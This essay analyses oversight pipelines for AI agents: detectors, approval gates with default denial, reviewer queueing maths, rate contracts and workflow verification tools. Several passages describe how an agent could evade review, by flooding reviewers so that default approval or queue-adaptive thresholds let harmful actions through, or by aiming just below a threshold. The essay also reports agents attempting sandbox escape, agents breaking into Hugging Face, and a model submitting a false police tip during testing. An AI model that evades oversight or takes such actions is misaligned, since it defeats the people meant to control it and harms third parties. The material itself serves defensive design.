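2. The detector flags the action, and it waits in the queue or with a reviewer.
3. After 59 minutes, the gate finds no ruling on the action and marks it as denied. It will ignore any later ruling on it.
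4. The gate discards the action and informs the agent. The log records a denial by timeout, which is a different event from a denial by a reviewer.
5. The agent may turn to other work or propose the same command again, which counts as a new action with a new deadline.

These steps invalidate part of the no-bypass proof, in which the reviewers could assume that an action stays in its slot until they decide. A late approval could now release a new command from the same slot, so the gate has to check that the action named in each ruling matches the one in the slot.

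Default denial also affects no-loss, which still applies after the gate has denied the action because a timeout is not a reviewer's decision. The operator can keep the case in the queue for later review, but under overload the queue then fills with cases whose outcome no longer affects the agent. If the operator removes the case instead, no-loss has to be weakened to cover only unresolved actions, and eventual review fails for that case.

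A pipeline can also deny an action immediately and leave the review for later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that works this way in test environments. When the classifier flags an attempt to escape the environment, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a human.

### What default denial costs

Timely resolution guarantees that every flagged action is resolved on time, but not that a reviewer looks at it. If every reviewer resigned, the gate would deny every flagged action after 59 minutes, and the requirement would still hold. It would also hold in the stalled pipeline in which the log and the reviewers wait for each other. To notice such failures, the operator has to measure the share of flagged actions that reviewers decide before the timer runs out.

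When reviews are missed, the agent's work suffers. If the detector flags 30 actions per hour and the reviewers can decide only 12, then in the long run at least 18 per hour will time out and be denied, whether or not they are harmful. Agents that retry denied commands add to the load. A task whose next step always raises a flag may stop altogether.

Approving actions by default would keep the work moving, but an agent could then get a harmful action past the reviewers by producing more flags than they can handle. With default denial, the extra flags mainly block the agent's own actions, although they also delay other agents that share the reviewers.

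Denial is a safe default only if doing nothing is safe. Waiting may cause more harm than acting when an agent requests approval to revoke a leaked password or complete a half-finished database migration. For such actions the operator needs a different default, such as restoring the database to its earlier state, and has to specify it before the deadline.

### SARC

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for AI agents in regulated work in which every rule that sends an action to a human must declare a "reversibility window", the time within which someone can undo the action without compounding costs. If no human can handle the case within the window, the system must deny the action. Besanson argues that approving by default would make the rule ineffective under load.

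In the paper's main example, an agent places purchase orders, and any order of €50,000 or more needs a manager's approval within 600 seconds. The gate suspends the order and sends it to the procurement managers. If a manager changes the order, the gate checks the new version from the start. If a manager denies it, the agent makes a new plan. If no manager decides in time, the algorithm ends the agent's whole run, so a timeout disrupts the agent's work more than a denial does.

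The sample specification also shows how the system can resolve an order without anyone reviewing it. Orders from new suppliers have a four-hour window, and the team that reviews them works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. If such an order arrives at 18:00 on a Friday, the system denies it before the team is back at work.

Besanson treats human review as workable if the expected wait for a reviewer is shorter than the window. Reviews can still finish late, because many individual waits can exceed the window even when the average doesn't, and reviewers also need time to decide. The specification assumes that procurement managers take six minutes per order on average, with exponentially distributed times. Even if a manager always started immediately, e^(−10/6), or about 19%, of reviews would take longer than ten minutes. The timer would still resolve these orders on time by denying them.

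Besanson tested the architecture in a simulation with 1,000 orders per run and 50 runs. The simulated agent's reward was the total amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and orders from new suppliers, about 13.5% of the total, needed a review. The simulation compared SARC with four other arrangements, including a general policy engine that checks rules written as code. The table gives averages per run:

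| Arrangement | Large orders executed in violation of the rule | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after execution | 26.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy engine | 0 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC did no better than the policy engine on either rule, but it reduced breaches of a soft spending threshold from about 937 to 99 per run. Besanson attributes this to a mechanism that slows further orders after a breach, and expects a policy engine with the same mechanism to show a similar reduction.

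The zeros in SARC's row depend on perfect checks. When the checks missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 large orders per run got through. Reviewing SARC's 160 cases at six minutes each would take about 16 hours.

The simulation provides little evidence about default denial itself. The reviewers were busy only about 42% of the time, so the simulation did not test an overload, when the default matters most. The orders were also synthetic, and the agent was a simple model of one that maximizes spending.

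### When the action has already run

A reversibility window has a clearer meaning for actions that run before anyone reviews them. An order that the gate still holds needs no undoing, so the ten minutes in SARC's example are really a choice about how long an order may wait. Once an action has run, the pipeline can still undo it by default if there is enough time:

time to detect + T + time to undo ≤ reversibility window

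Suppose a bank can recall a payment within 24 hours of sending it. If the detector flags the payment after 25 hours, even an immediate review is too late to recall it. Other actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be reversed once taken. For these, the only default left is to pause the agent so that it cannot take further actions.

OpenAI adopted this default in its August 2026 plan for monitoring training runs, evaluations and internal coding agents. Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and these staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

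If both limits hold, the activity stops about an hour after it surfaces. The agents may keep acting during that hour, and the pause does not undo what they have done. In August, the plan still depended on people, because a run continued if nobody answered the page. OpenAI was working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations in that case, after "a short period of time". With a specific time limit, the plan would guarantee that an evaluation stops even if no one responds. OpenAI was also developing tools to halt runs by workload, agent or type of evaluation, which matters because a pause has to reach every agent involved.

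OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left ample time for a pause, but the team would still have had to judge the alert correctly. A default applies only when nobody decides, so it would not have changed the outcome of the June 2026 alert, which staff investigated before allowing the activity to continue.

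### Time before the flag

A deadline that starts when an action is flagged does not limit how long a harmful action goes unnoticed. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

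Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", even though the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic ended the testing process and added a validation mechanism for future tests.

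A rule that someone must respond within an hour of a flag would not have shortened the 72 days, because the hour would have started on September 28. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, but that duty would not have shortened the 72 days either, because a company can only report what it has discovered.

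An operator might try to set a limit D on the time to detection as well:

□(executed(a) ∧ harmful(a) ⇒ ◇≤D flagged(a))

This has the form of a bounded response, but no module observes whether an action is harmful. The log cannot show a violation until someone recognizes the harm, which may take months. In the example pipeline, the detector must reach a verdict within two minutes, but it may wrongly clear a harmful action. The action then runs without a flag, and all four requirements still hold.

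The operator can set deadlines only for events that the log records. For example, the operator could require a second check of every form submission within a day of its execution, whether or not the detector flagged it. That check might also have missed the false tip, but it would have given Anthropic a chance to find it on July 19.

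## When several detectors share the same reviewers

A second detector for form submissions would usually send its flags to the people who already review the first detector's flags. Those reviewers may be able to handle either detector's flags alone but not both. The gate's timer would still deny overdue actions, but the reviewers would review fewer and fewer of the flagged actions.

### Two detectors that pass separately

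The arrival rate λ is the average number of flags per hour. The service rate μ is the number of cases one reviewer can decide per hour, so c reviewers can decide cμ. Utilisation, ρ = λ/(cμ), is the share of this capacity that the flags need.

Suppose four reviewers take 10 minutes per case on average. Each decides 6 cases an hour, and together they decide 24. A detector that sends 12.5 flags an hour uses 52% of their time. Some flags still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others. The Erlang C formula gives the probability C that a new flag finds every reviewer busy. In the version in TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models*, with A = λ/μ, it is

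C = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (A^c/c!) / (1 − ρ)

Mean wait = C / (cμ − λ)

For one detector and four reviewers, A = 12.5/6 = 2.083. The terms before X add to 1 + 2.083 + 2.170 + 1.507 = 6.760, and X = 0.785/0.479 = 1.638. So C = 1.638/8.398 = 0.195, and the mean wait is 0.195/11.5 = 0.017 hours, or about 1 minute. About one flag in 600 waits longer than the 25 minutes the operator allowed for the queue.

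The formula assumes that flags arrive independently and that review times are exponentially distributed. It also assumes that nobody leaves the queue before being served (Technion's *Lecture Markovian Queues Erlang C*), so it does not apply if a timer can remove a case before review.

The operator adds a second detector for another group of agents. It examines different actions, so no action gets two flags. It also sends 12.5 flags an hour, and if it were the only detector using the four reviewers, its flags would have the same one-minute wait. Together the two detectors send 25 flags an hour to reviewers who can decide 24. The backlog grows by about one flag an hour, so after 30 days, or 720 hours, about 720 flags are waiting. A new flag then waits about 720/24 = 30 hours.

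A fifth reviewer raises capacity to 30 an hour. Then A = 4.167, the terms before X add up to 38.46, and X = 62.79. This gives C = 62.79/101.25 = 0.620 and a long-run mean wait of 0.620/5 = 0.124 hours, or about 7.4 minutes. If the fifth reviewer starts after 30 days, the team first needs 720/5 = 144 hours, or six days, to clear the backlog.

| Reviewers | Flags per hour | Utilisation | Flags that have to wait | Mean wait |
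|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 52% | 20% | 1 minute |
| 4 | 18 | 75% | 51% | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 22 | 92% | 82% | 25 minutes |
| 4 | 23 | 96% | 91% | 55 minutes |
| 4 | 25 | 104% | Eventually all | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 25 | 83% | 62% | 7.4 minutes |

As flags arrive more often, the wait rises slowly at first and then very fast, more than doubling between 22 and 23 flags an hour. Besanson applies the same formula to cases that AI agents escalate to people and concludes that an operator cannot choose the escalation rule independently of the staffing. The mean also doesn't show how long some flags wait. With five reviewers and both detectors, about 8% of flags still wait longer than 25 minutes.

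### Overload and the order of service

The proof of eventual review does not limit how fast flags arrive, so it still holds under overload if the queue has unlimited room and reviewers always take the oldest case. A flag that arrives after 30 days waits about 30 hours for review, and one that arrives after a year waits about 15 days.

If the overload continues, timely review fails for any fixed deadline. After t hours of overload, the backlog is about t cases and a new flag waits about t/24 hours. Flags start to miss a one-hour deadline after about a day, and a one-week deadline after about 24 weeks. A reviewer still decides every flag eventually, so proving only eventual review does not rule out overload.

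Other orders of service can also break eventual review. If reviewers take the newest case first, they reach a waiting flag only if they catch up with everything that arrived after it. With 25 arrivals and 24 decisions an hour, the chance of this is 24/25, so one waiting flag in 25 is never reviewed. The operator may not notice, because the flags that do get a review wait only about an hour on average, even as the backlog grows. Judged by the waits of decided cases alone, newest-first looks much better than oldest-first, under which the average wait after 30 days would be 30 hours and rising.

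Priority service leads to starvation only if the flags with priority take up all the reviewers' time. If the first detector's flags have priority over the second's, the reviewers spend 12.5 of their 24 decisions an hour on the first detector, which leaves 11.5 for the second detector's 12.5 flags. The second detector's backlog grows by one flag an hour, but each of its flags is still eventually reviewed. If the first detector alone sent 25 flags an hour, the reviewers would eventually stop reaching the second detector's flags.

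Ranking all flags by a risk score causes starvation even at the original rates. The reviewers keep up with the higher-scoring flags, but roughly the lowest-scoring 4% pile up. This at least makes the choice of neglected cases deliberate, rather than leaving it to chance as newest-first service does.

A fixed-size queue that discards whatever does not fit loses at least one flag an hour in the long run, which violates both no-loss and eventual review. The example pipeline's queue avoids this by refusing flags when it is full.

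### Contracts with a rate and a burst

To prove a time limit without modelling both detectors together, the operator can put numbers into their contracts. Each detector promises a long-run rate r and a maximum burst b:

flags in any period of t hours ≤ rt + b

The promise must limit bursts as well as the long-run average. "At most 12 flags an hour in the long run" permits a thousand flags this afternoon if enough quiet weeks follow, and no finite log can show a violation. Adding a burst limit makes the promise a safety property, because once a log contains too many flags for the time it covers, no later events can undo the violation.

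Suppose each of two detectors is guaranteed to send at most 12 flags an hour plus a burst of 4. Together they send at most 24t + 8 flags in t hours. The reviewers' contract assumes only this combined limit, so it doesn't matter how many detectors there are or how they work, provided their total stays within it. In return, the reviewers guarantee that four of them are on duty, that each review takes at most 10 minutes, and that they take the oldest case first.

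Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a bound on the backlog that fits these contracts. Naito's subject is institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, which receive more material as AI makes it cheaper to write. Let Q(t) be the review time that the backlog needs at the start of period t, A(t) the review time that new cases add during it, and K the review time available per period. Then

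Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

If new work exceeds capacity by at most B in total over any run of consecutive periods, the backlog never exceeds Q(0) + B, where Q(0) is the initial backlog. The backlog grows without limit if new work exceeds capacity on average.

In the example, four reviewers supply K = 240 minutes of review per hour. The detectors may send 24 cases an hour, which take all 240 minutes, plus a burst of 8 cases, which takes another B = 80 minutes. If 32 cases arrive in the first hour, 8 remain at the end. Further hours with 24 cases each leave the backlog at 8, and an hour with 20 cases cuts it to 4.

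If the queue starts empty, there is a most recent hour that began with no backlog. The reviewers have used all 240 minutes of every full hour since then, so the present backlog is the work that has arrived since, minus 240 minutes for each hour. The detectors' guarantees limit that difference to 80 minutes.

Four reviewers working as a single pool would clear 80 minutes of work in 20 minutes, but two people cannot normally speed up a review by splitting it. Allowing for this raises the bound to 25 minutes, which is exactly the operator's limit for the queue. That limit follows from the guarantees in the detectors' and reviewers' contracts, without a model of the detectors. The proof goes in one direction, from the detectors to the reviewers, so there is no circular dependence to check.

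If the operator adds a third detector with the same promise, the total rises to 36 flags an hour, which is more than the reviewers' contract assumes. The operator can see this from the contracts before installing anything. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, warn that agents which are safe individually may be unsafe together, and recommend testing the complete system. Such testing may be the only way to find behaviour that nobody foresees. Reviewer load is easier to check, because the operator knows in advance how the modules affect each other and can add up the effects.

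The bound has several conditions:

- It does not remove an existing backlog. If 720 cases are waiting when the contracts take effect, they may go on waiting, because the detectors may use the full capacity. A fifth reviewer would leave at least 6 spare reviews an hour in the long run and clear the 720 in about five days.
- It depends on the 10-minute maximum. If reviews merely average 10 minutes and vary at random, a total rate of exactly 24 an hour lets the expected wait grow without limit. The promised rates must then add up to less than capacity, and the result is a probability of a long wait instead of a maximum.
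- It needs constant staffing. Eight hours without reviewers at night would add up to 192 cases, and the burst figure would have to include them.

A promise about the number of flags also doesn't cover how hard the cases are. If reviews started taking 12 minutes each, four reviewers could decide only 20 cases an hour, and the two detectors would overload them without breaking their contracts. Naito therefore treats load as the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs, and expects that limiting only the number of submissions would encourage people to write longer ones. An agent's actions may similarly become harder to review as its tasks grow longer.

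### Flags above a detector's allowance

A detector cannot control how many suspicious actions the agents propose. Suppose 40 actions in one hour deserve a flag, but the detector is allowed only 12 flags plus a burst of 4. It must exceed that limit, clear some of the actions or leave some undecided. Clearing actions that deserve a flag would satisfy the contract but defeat the detector's purpose.

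The safe choice is to hold the excess at the gate, which a small program called a token bucket can do. It starts with four tokens and adds one every five minutes, up to a maximum of four. Each flag uses a token, and when none is left, the next suspicious action stays in its slot until a new token arrives. The detector therefore sends at most 12t + 4 flags in any t hours, whatever the agents do.

If one detector finds 15 suspicious actions an hour, its backlog of held actions grows by three an hour, and its two-minute limit no longer holds for the excess. Reviewers still check the other detector's flags within 25 minutes. The overload affects only the agents that caused it, and the gate's timer denies any of their actions that wait too long.

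Strict allowances waste reviewers' time when one detector raises few flags and the other raises many. The operator could put flags that exceed a detector's allowance into a second queue, which reviewers use only when the main queue is empty. A flag within the allowance might then have to wait for a reviewer to finish a case from the second queue, but this adds at most the length of one review.

Under Naito's alternative, a patent applicant may exceed the allowance if someone whose identity the office has verified first waits in person, for example two hours for each extra application and up to sixteen for a very complex one. The wait discourages mass submission without anyone judging the content. It would not restrain a software agent, which loses little by waiting, unless the delay also hurt the people who deploy it. Naito does not recommend in-person waiting as it stands, because it burdens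 people with disabilities and those in remote regions.

When the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, Reid and colleagues recommend adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Pausing agents reduces the number of suspicious actions as well as the number of flags. They also recommend setting the maximum load per reviewer separately for each level of risk.

Extra reviewers do not help for long if the load grows by a constant percentage. Naito calculates that if load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. After that, the operator can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting a smaller and smaller share of the cases. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, use the same backlog equation for reviewing what AI agents do. In their model, the number of cases depends on new tools and permissions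 as well as on risky actions, so an agent that gains access to a payment system may create more review work before it makes any payments. Operators should recheck the allowances when they extend an agent's permissions, even if the detector stays the same.

### When cases come back

So far each flag has needed one review, but reviewers add to their own load if they send some cases back to the queue. If one review in six sends the case back, 25 new flags an hour lead to 25/(1 − 1/6) = 30 reviews an hour, the full capacity of five reviewers. The detectors' contracts cannot guarantee anything about returns, so a limit on them belongs in the reviewers' contract. With the earlier limit of three returns per case, a flag could need four reviews, so in the worst case four reviewers could guarantee to handle only 6 flags an hour instead of 24.

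Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study a less visible way for cases to return to reviewers. An operator who cannot hire more reviewers might give the existing ones an AI assistant that drafts each decision. The drafts save time, but when a reviewer misses an error in one, the case comes back later as extra work. In the model, one team handles tasks that arrive at random, and any extra work counts towards the time for the original task.

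Their main example compares two ways of working. Without AI, a task takes one hour on average, with little variation. With AI, a person checks each draft for half an hour, and 15% of tasks come back and take more than two further hours on average. The average falls to 0.85 hours per task, but the times vary much more. For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the mean wait is

λE[T²] / (2(1 − λE[T]))

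where T is the total time a task takes and E[·] means the average. Because the formula squares T, a few very long tasks can outweigh many small savings. At one task every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The AI version has the shorter wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, where the team without AI is close to its limit. If the team is already overloaded, AI drafts can help only if checking them plus the expected rework takes less time than doing the tasks by hand.

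In a second part of the model, reviewers decide which drafts to check. Checking one draft delays all the cases behind it, so the reviewers who minimise total cost check only drafts whose probability of error exceeds

θ / (κK)

θ is the loss from delay, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one example, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common, so reviewers pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it.

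Bartolucci and Vivo derive these results mathematically and illustrate them with numbers they chose, not data from real teams. If real reviewers behave this way, a queue can look healthy because people have stopped checking. A time limit in the reviewers' contract makes it more tempting to stop. Naito avoids the problem by counting a case as finished only after a review of the required depth and carrying unfinished work over to the next period, so the operator can see the backlog grow.

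### When the detector becomes less reliable

A detector's flag rate may also change because the detector gets worse, for instance when agents start doing work the detector was not trained on. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system that gives each task a risk score, handles low scores automatically and sends high scores to people. The system's reliability switches at random between a normal state and "drift", in which the same score means a higher expected cost of error.

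They derive a threshold for human review that minimises the total cost of errors, labour and delay. The threshold rises as the queue gets longer, so fewer tasks go to people. It falls during drift, provided the added cost of errors outweighs the added cost of using reviewers' time.

They also find a limit that no choice of threshold can overcome. In each state, a safety standard requires the system to send tasks to human reviewers at or above a minimum rate. If the average of these minimum rates, weighted by the time spent in each state, exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the operator must either break the standard or let the queue grow indefinitely.

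In the example pipeline, suppose the detectors together must send 20 flags an hour in normal operation and 50 during drift, and that drift occurs a fifth of the time. The average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 flags an hour, which is too many for four reviewers, although they could easily handle the normal rate. Five reviewers can handle the average, but a ten-hour period of drift still adds about 200 cases to their queue. If there is no limit on how long drift can last, no burst figure is large enough to cover it, and the operator can keep the 25-minute limit only by holding the excess at the gate.

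Wang and Rachev tested three policies in a simulation with 10 tasks a minute. Five reviewers could each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, or 6 in total, although the paper gives the total as 7.5. Drift began after 20 minutes on average and lasted 5 minutes.

| Threshold | Average cost | Average queue length | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adapts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
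| Adapts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Nearly all of the saving came from adapting to the queue. Responding to drift cut costs by only another 3.5%, but it nearly halved the rate of severe errors. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes, and their speed did not change with the workload.

A threshold that rises with the queue has the same weakness as approval by default, because an agent working against its overseers could flood the queue and then get a harmful action cleared. Wang and Rachev's model rules out this attack by assuming that tasks arrive at random. Bartolucci and Vivo note that an adversary who knows which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold, and they suggest choosing some of the checks at random. With a fixed threshold and a token bucket, a flood of suspicious actions would not make the detector more lenient.

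## Checking the workflow before it is deployed

The contracts for the example pipeline help only if the deployed software follows them. Developers usually build such software with an orchestration framework, a library that connects model calls, tools and human approvals into a workflow. One wrong connection can let an action bypass the gate or leave a case where nobody will find it. Several tools published in 2026 look for these mistakes before the workflow runs.

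### A model that may output anything

Most of these tools verify only the ordinary software around the language model and assume that the model itself may output anything. If the software meets a requirement for every possible model output, it does so even when the model is mistaken, deceptive or following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They declare the model call as a method that returns an action but has no body. Because the verifier has no code to inspect, the proof must cover every action the declared type allows.

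The example pipeline already assumes that the agent may propose anything at any time. If the detector is also a language model, a verifier can similarly assume that it may clear or flag any action for no reason. No-bypass still holds as long as ordinary software attaches the right action to each verdict, because the gate runs nothing without a clearance or an approval.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) sorts an agent's rules by how much they depend on the model. A rule is "enforced" if it holds for every proposal the model could make, "delegated" if it holds only while the model's proposals obey it, and "broken" if it can fail even when they do. For example, an agent may be required never to send email outside the company. That rule is enforced if the software checks every address, delegated if it appears only in the prompt, and broken if the software itself copies every message to an outside archive.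 An operator can use the delegated rules to find where a software check is missing.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes the opposite, that every model step can produce the right result if it has the right inputs. It then checks whether any step lacks an input, but a workflow that passes this check can still fail if a model step produces a wrong result from the right inputs.

Treating the model as unconstrained suits safety better than liveness. Moon and Varshney's proof has the model supply an action at every step, but a real model call may never return. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) rules out deadlock by deriving each agent's program from one description of the whole workflow, but it leaves the problem of calls that never return for future work. Even if every call returns, the model could choose another round each time, and the workflow would never finish.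 A verifier therefore cannot prove a liveness property that depends on the model's choices without making assumptions about those choices.

### Agentproof: turning code into a graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) presents a tool that reads a workflow from the developer's code and checks it as a graph. The tool supports four frameworks, which describe workflows differently. In LangGraph, the developer declares each step and connection. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and a setting determines their order. AutoGen can take the order from a list of agents in a group chat, and Google's ADK nests agents inside one another.

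The tool turns all of these into a directed graph. Each node has a type, such as model call, tool, router, human or exit, and each edge is a possible transition. It then makes six structural checks:

1. Every exit is reachable from the entry.
2. Every node reachable from the entry has a path to some exit.
3. Every node other than an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge out of a router is conditional.
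5. The graph contains a human node, if the operator requires one.
6. Every tool node declares which tools it uses.

When a check fails, the tool can print a path that shows the problem. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority email but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The path runs from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal-priority handler, and stops at the drafting step.

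The fifth check is weak because one human node anywhere in the graph satisfies it. An optional stronger test takes a list of sensitive tools, removes all human nodes from the graph, and searches again from the entry. If the search reaches a sensitive tool, there is a path to that tool without a human on it.

A workflow can pass this test and still violate no-bypass. The test doesn't check what the human decided, so a workflow passes even if the "denied" edge also leads to the deletion tool. It also doesn't account for repetition, so after one approved deletion, the agent might loop back to the tool and delete a different directory without a second review.

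### Combining the graph with a policy

The repetition problem concerns the order of events, which Agentproof handles with policies. The developer writes a policy in a small language with seven forms, and the tool compiles it into a finite automaton that reads events and enters a violation state if the policy is broken. The tool then explores pairs of a graph node and an automaton state, starting with the entry node and the automaton's initial state. It follows each edge and updates the automaton at each node. If the automaton reaches the violation state, the tool reports the path.

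A graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states have at most 24 node-state pairs, so the search is quick. It covers every path in the graph, including paths that the real router would never take. It can therefore raise false alarms, but it won't miss a violation if the graph is correct.

The policy "delete → F review" closes the repetition gap. In standard temporal logic, it would mean that a review eventually follows a deletion, but in Agentproof it means that the review must come before the next deletion. Combined with the test for human-free paths, the policy ensures that every deletion has its own review.

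The same meaning makes the form useless for requiring eventual review. Under "flag → F decide", a single flag that nobody decides is not a violation, because no second flag follows, but two flags in a row are a violation even if reviewers decide both a minute later. One of the sample policies, "deploy → F approve", accepts a single deployment that nobody approves.

All seven forms express safety properties, since the automaton can only recognise violations that show up in a finite run. The language also has no operators for the past, so a developer cannot directly write "an approval came before this deployment". The test for human-free paths partly makes up for this.

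Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five workflows (28%) had a structural defect:

- Two had dead ends.
- One had an exit that no path reached.
- One had a router with unconditional edges.
- One had a tool node that declared no tools.

Ten workflows (56%) had no human node, which is a defect only if the task needs one. Xavier and colleagues report one false alarm and 75% precision for this check, which implies that three of the ten were clear violations and six were arguable.

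They warn that these shares are not rates in the field, because they designed the collection to include known mistakes, but the results show that the tool finds the kinds of defect it checks for. Workflow size is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The policy search also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed by chance.

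### Possible and inevitable completion

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, describe a run that cost $47,000 because several agents kept passing work to one another. In their reconstruction, an analysis step and a verification step form a loop with no exit. Agentproof's second check would catch this loop. But if the developer added an edge from the verification step to an exit, the check would pass, even if the model never selected that edge.

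A loop of three nodes shows the difference. A case goes from the queue to a reviewer, who either decides it, which leads to the exit, or asks for more evidence, which sends it back to the queue:

queue → reviewer → evidence → queue

reviewer → exit

The workflow passes the check because every node has a path to the exit, but the sequence "queue, reviewer, evidence" can still repeat forever. In branching-time logic, the check establishes AG EF(exit), which means that reaching the exit always remains possible. Guaranteeing that every run reaches the exit would require AF(exit). Agentproof cannot detect the endless run because its definitions count only finite sequences as traces.

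Assuming strong fairness of the reviewer's decision would exclude the endless run but, as with returned cases in the proof of eventual review, it would assume what the operator wants to prove. The tool could instead remove the exits from the graph and look for a cycle reachable from the entry, which requires no fairness assumption. If there is no cycle and no dead end, every run reaches an exit, provided that each step finishes. The loop above fails this test because it can run forever. If the operator allows at most three returns, the number of returns left becomes part of each node. The graph then has 11 nodes before the exit and no cycle, so every run ends within 11 steps.

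Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a more general result for workflows in which a failed check can send work back to a step that had already finished. Each such repair restores the attempt budgets of the steps it reruns. If every step had its own repair limit, two steps could go on repairing each other forever. They therefore use one repair budget R for the whole workflow, which limits the total number of attempts to

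(R + 1) × (sum of the steps' attempt budgets)

With five steps, three attempts each and R = 2, a run makes at most 45 attempts. An operator can calculate this limit before the run starts. The run may still use up its budget and stop before the work is finished.

Other tools do not check that a workflow must eventually complete. *TraceFix* (2026) checks that agents cannot deadlock but omits liveness by design, because a reviewer may legitimately reject work indefinitely, and requiring termination would exclude correct protocols. However, every proposal can eventually be reviewed without the workflow terminating, since a reviewer who rejects one revision after another still decides each one. The tool by Chen and colleagues counts a human checkpoint as a valid end of a path, since the workflow may pause there for approval. It therefore does not distinguish a case that waits forever for a reviewer's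 answer from a finished one.

### AgentVerify: families of requirements

*AgentVerify* (2026) groups its 23 temporal-logic templates for requirements by subject: six for the agent's memory, seven for tool calls, five for calls to external skills and services, and five for interactions with people. For example, one memory template forbids writing personal data, and one tool template forbids sending an email after a deletion. A developer can change one group without rewriting the others.

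The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* presents this as compositional specification, in which separate specialists can audit separate families. The library combines requirements that must all hold. This is easier than combining modules because no requirement relies on another.

One variant of the tool does combine modules, splitting the agent into memory, tool dispatcher, service gateway and human interface, and checking each under assumptions about the others. The developers make this split by hand and appeal to a composition theorem without stating its conditions, which matter most when modules rely on each other for liveness.

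The library requires human approval before high-risk tool calls. For critical actions, it requires a person's confirmation within k steps, which may come after the action has run. The limit counts steps rather than time, so if the agent stops while it waits, no steps pass and the reviewer can take a week.

One template requires that every request to an external service eventually gets a response, which is a liveness property. The reported settings require the response within 50 steps, which turns the requirement into a safety property. Support for unbounded liveness in the tool's monitor is future work.

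The evaluation used 15 invented scenarios with violations, each paired with a safe version. Each method had to judge from the events of a run whether it contained a violation. The reported accuracies and miss rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Accuracy | Violations found, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic on the complete trace | 86.67% | 13 |
| Local conditions before and after each action | 80.00% | 12 |
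| Hand-written rules without temporal logic | 46.67% | 7 |
| Assume-guarantee variant | 26.67% | 4 |
| Trained text classifier | 13.33% | 2 on average |
| Temporal-logic monitor with step limits | 6.67% | 1 |

The best method beat local conditions by one scenario, a difference that is not statistically significant. The assume-guarantee variant missed 11 violations. A sound assume-guarantee proof cannot accept a system that produces a violating trace, so the fault must be in this variant's contracts, its split into modules or its model of the agent. The misses therefore show a risk of hand-made decompositions, not a flaw in the proof rules.

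The experiment also did not test what a developer would want to know before deployment, because every method judged runs that had already happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the study at high risk of bias.

### Containment Verification: proving the program

Moon and Varshney prove properties of a framework's code, using a technique called refinement. They write two state machines, a simple specification M and a detailed model I of the program. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) judges one step at a time. It looks at the state s before the step, the model's action a, the resulting event e and the state s′ afterwards. The proof needs four facts:

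1. M satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions the model could choose.
2. The starting states of M and I match.
3. Whenever the two are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
4. If a step of M satisfies the policy for M, the matching step of I satisfies the policy for I.

By induction, M can imitate every run of I step by step, so every step of I satisfies the policy. Dafny checks all four facts.

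No-bypass fits this form well. The policy would require that if e executes an action, s already contains a clearance or approval naming that action. Eventual review does not fit because no single step can violate it.

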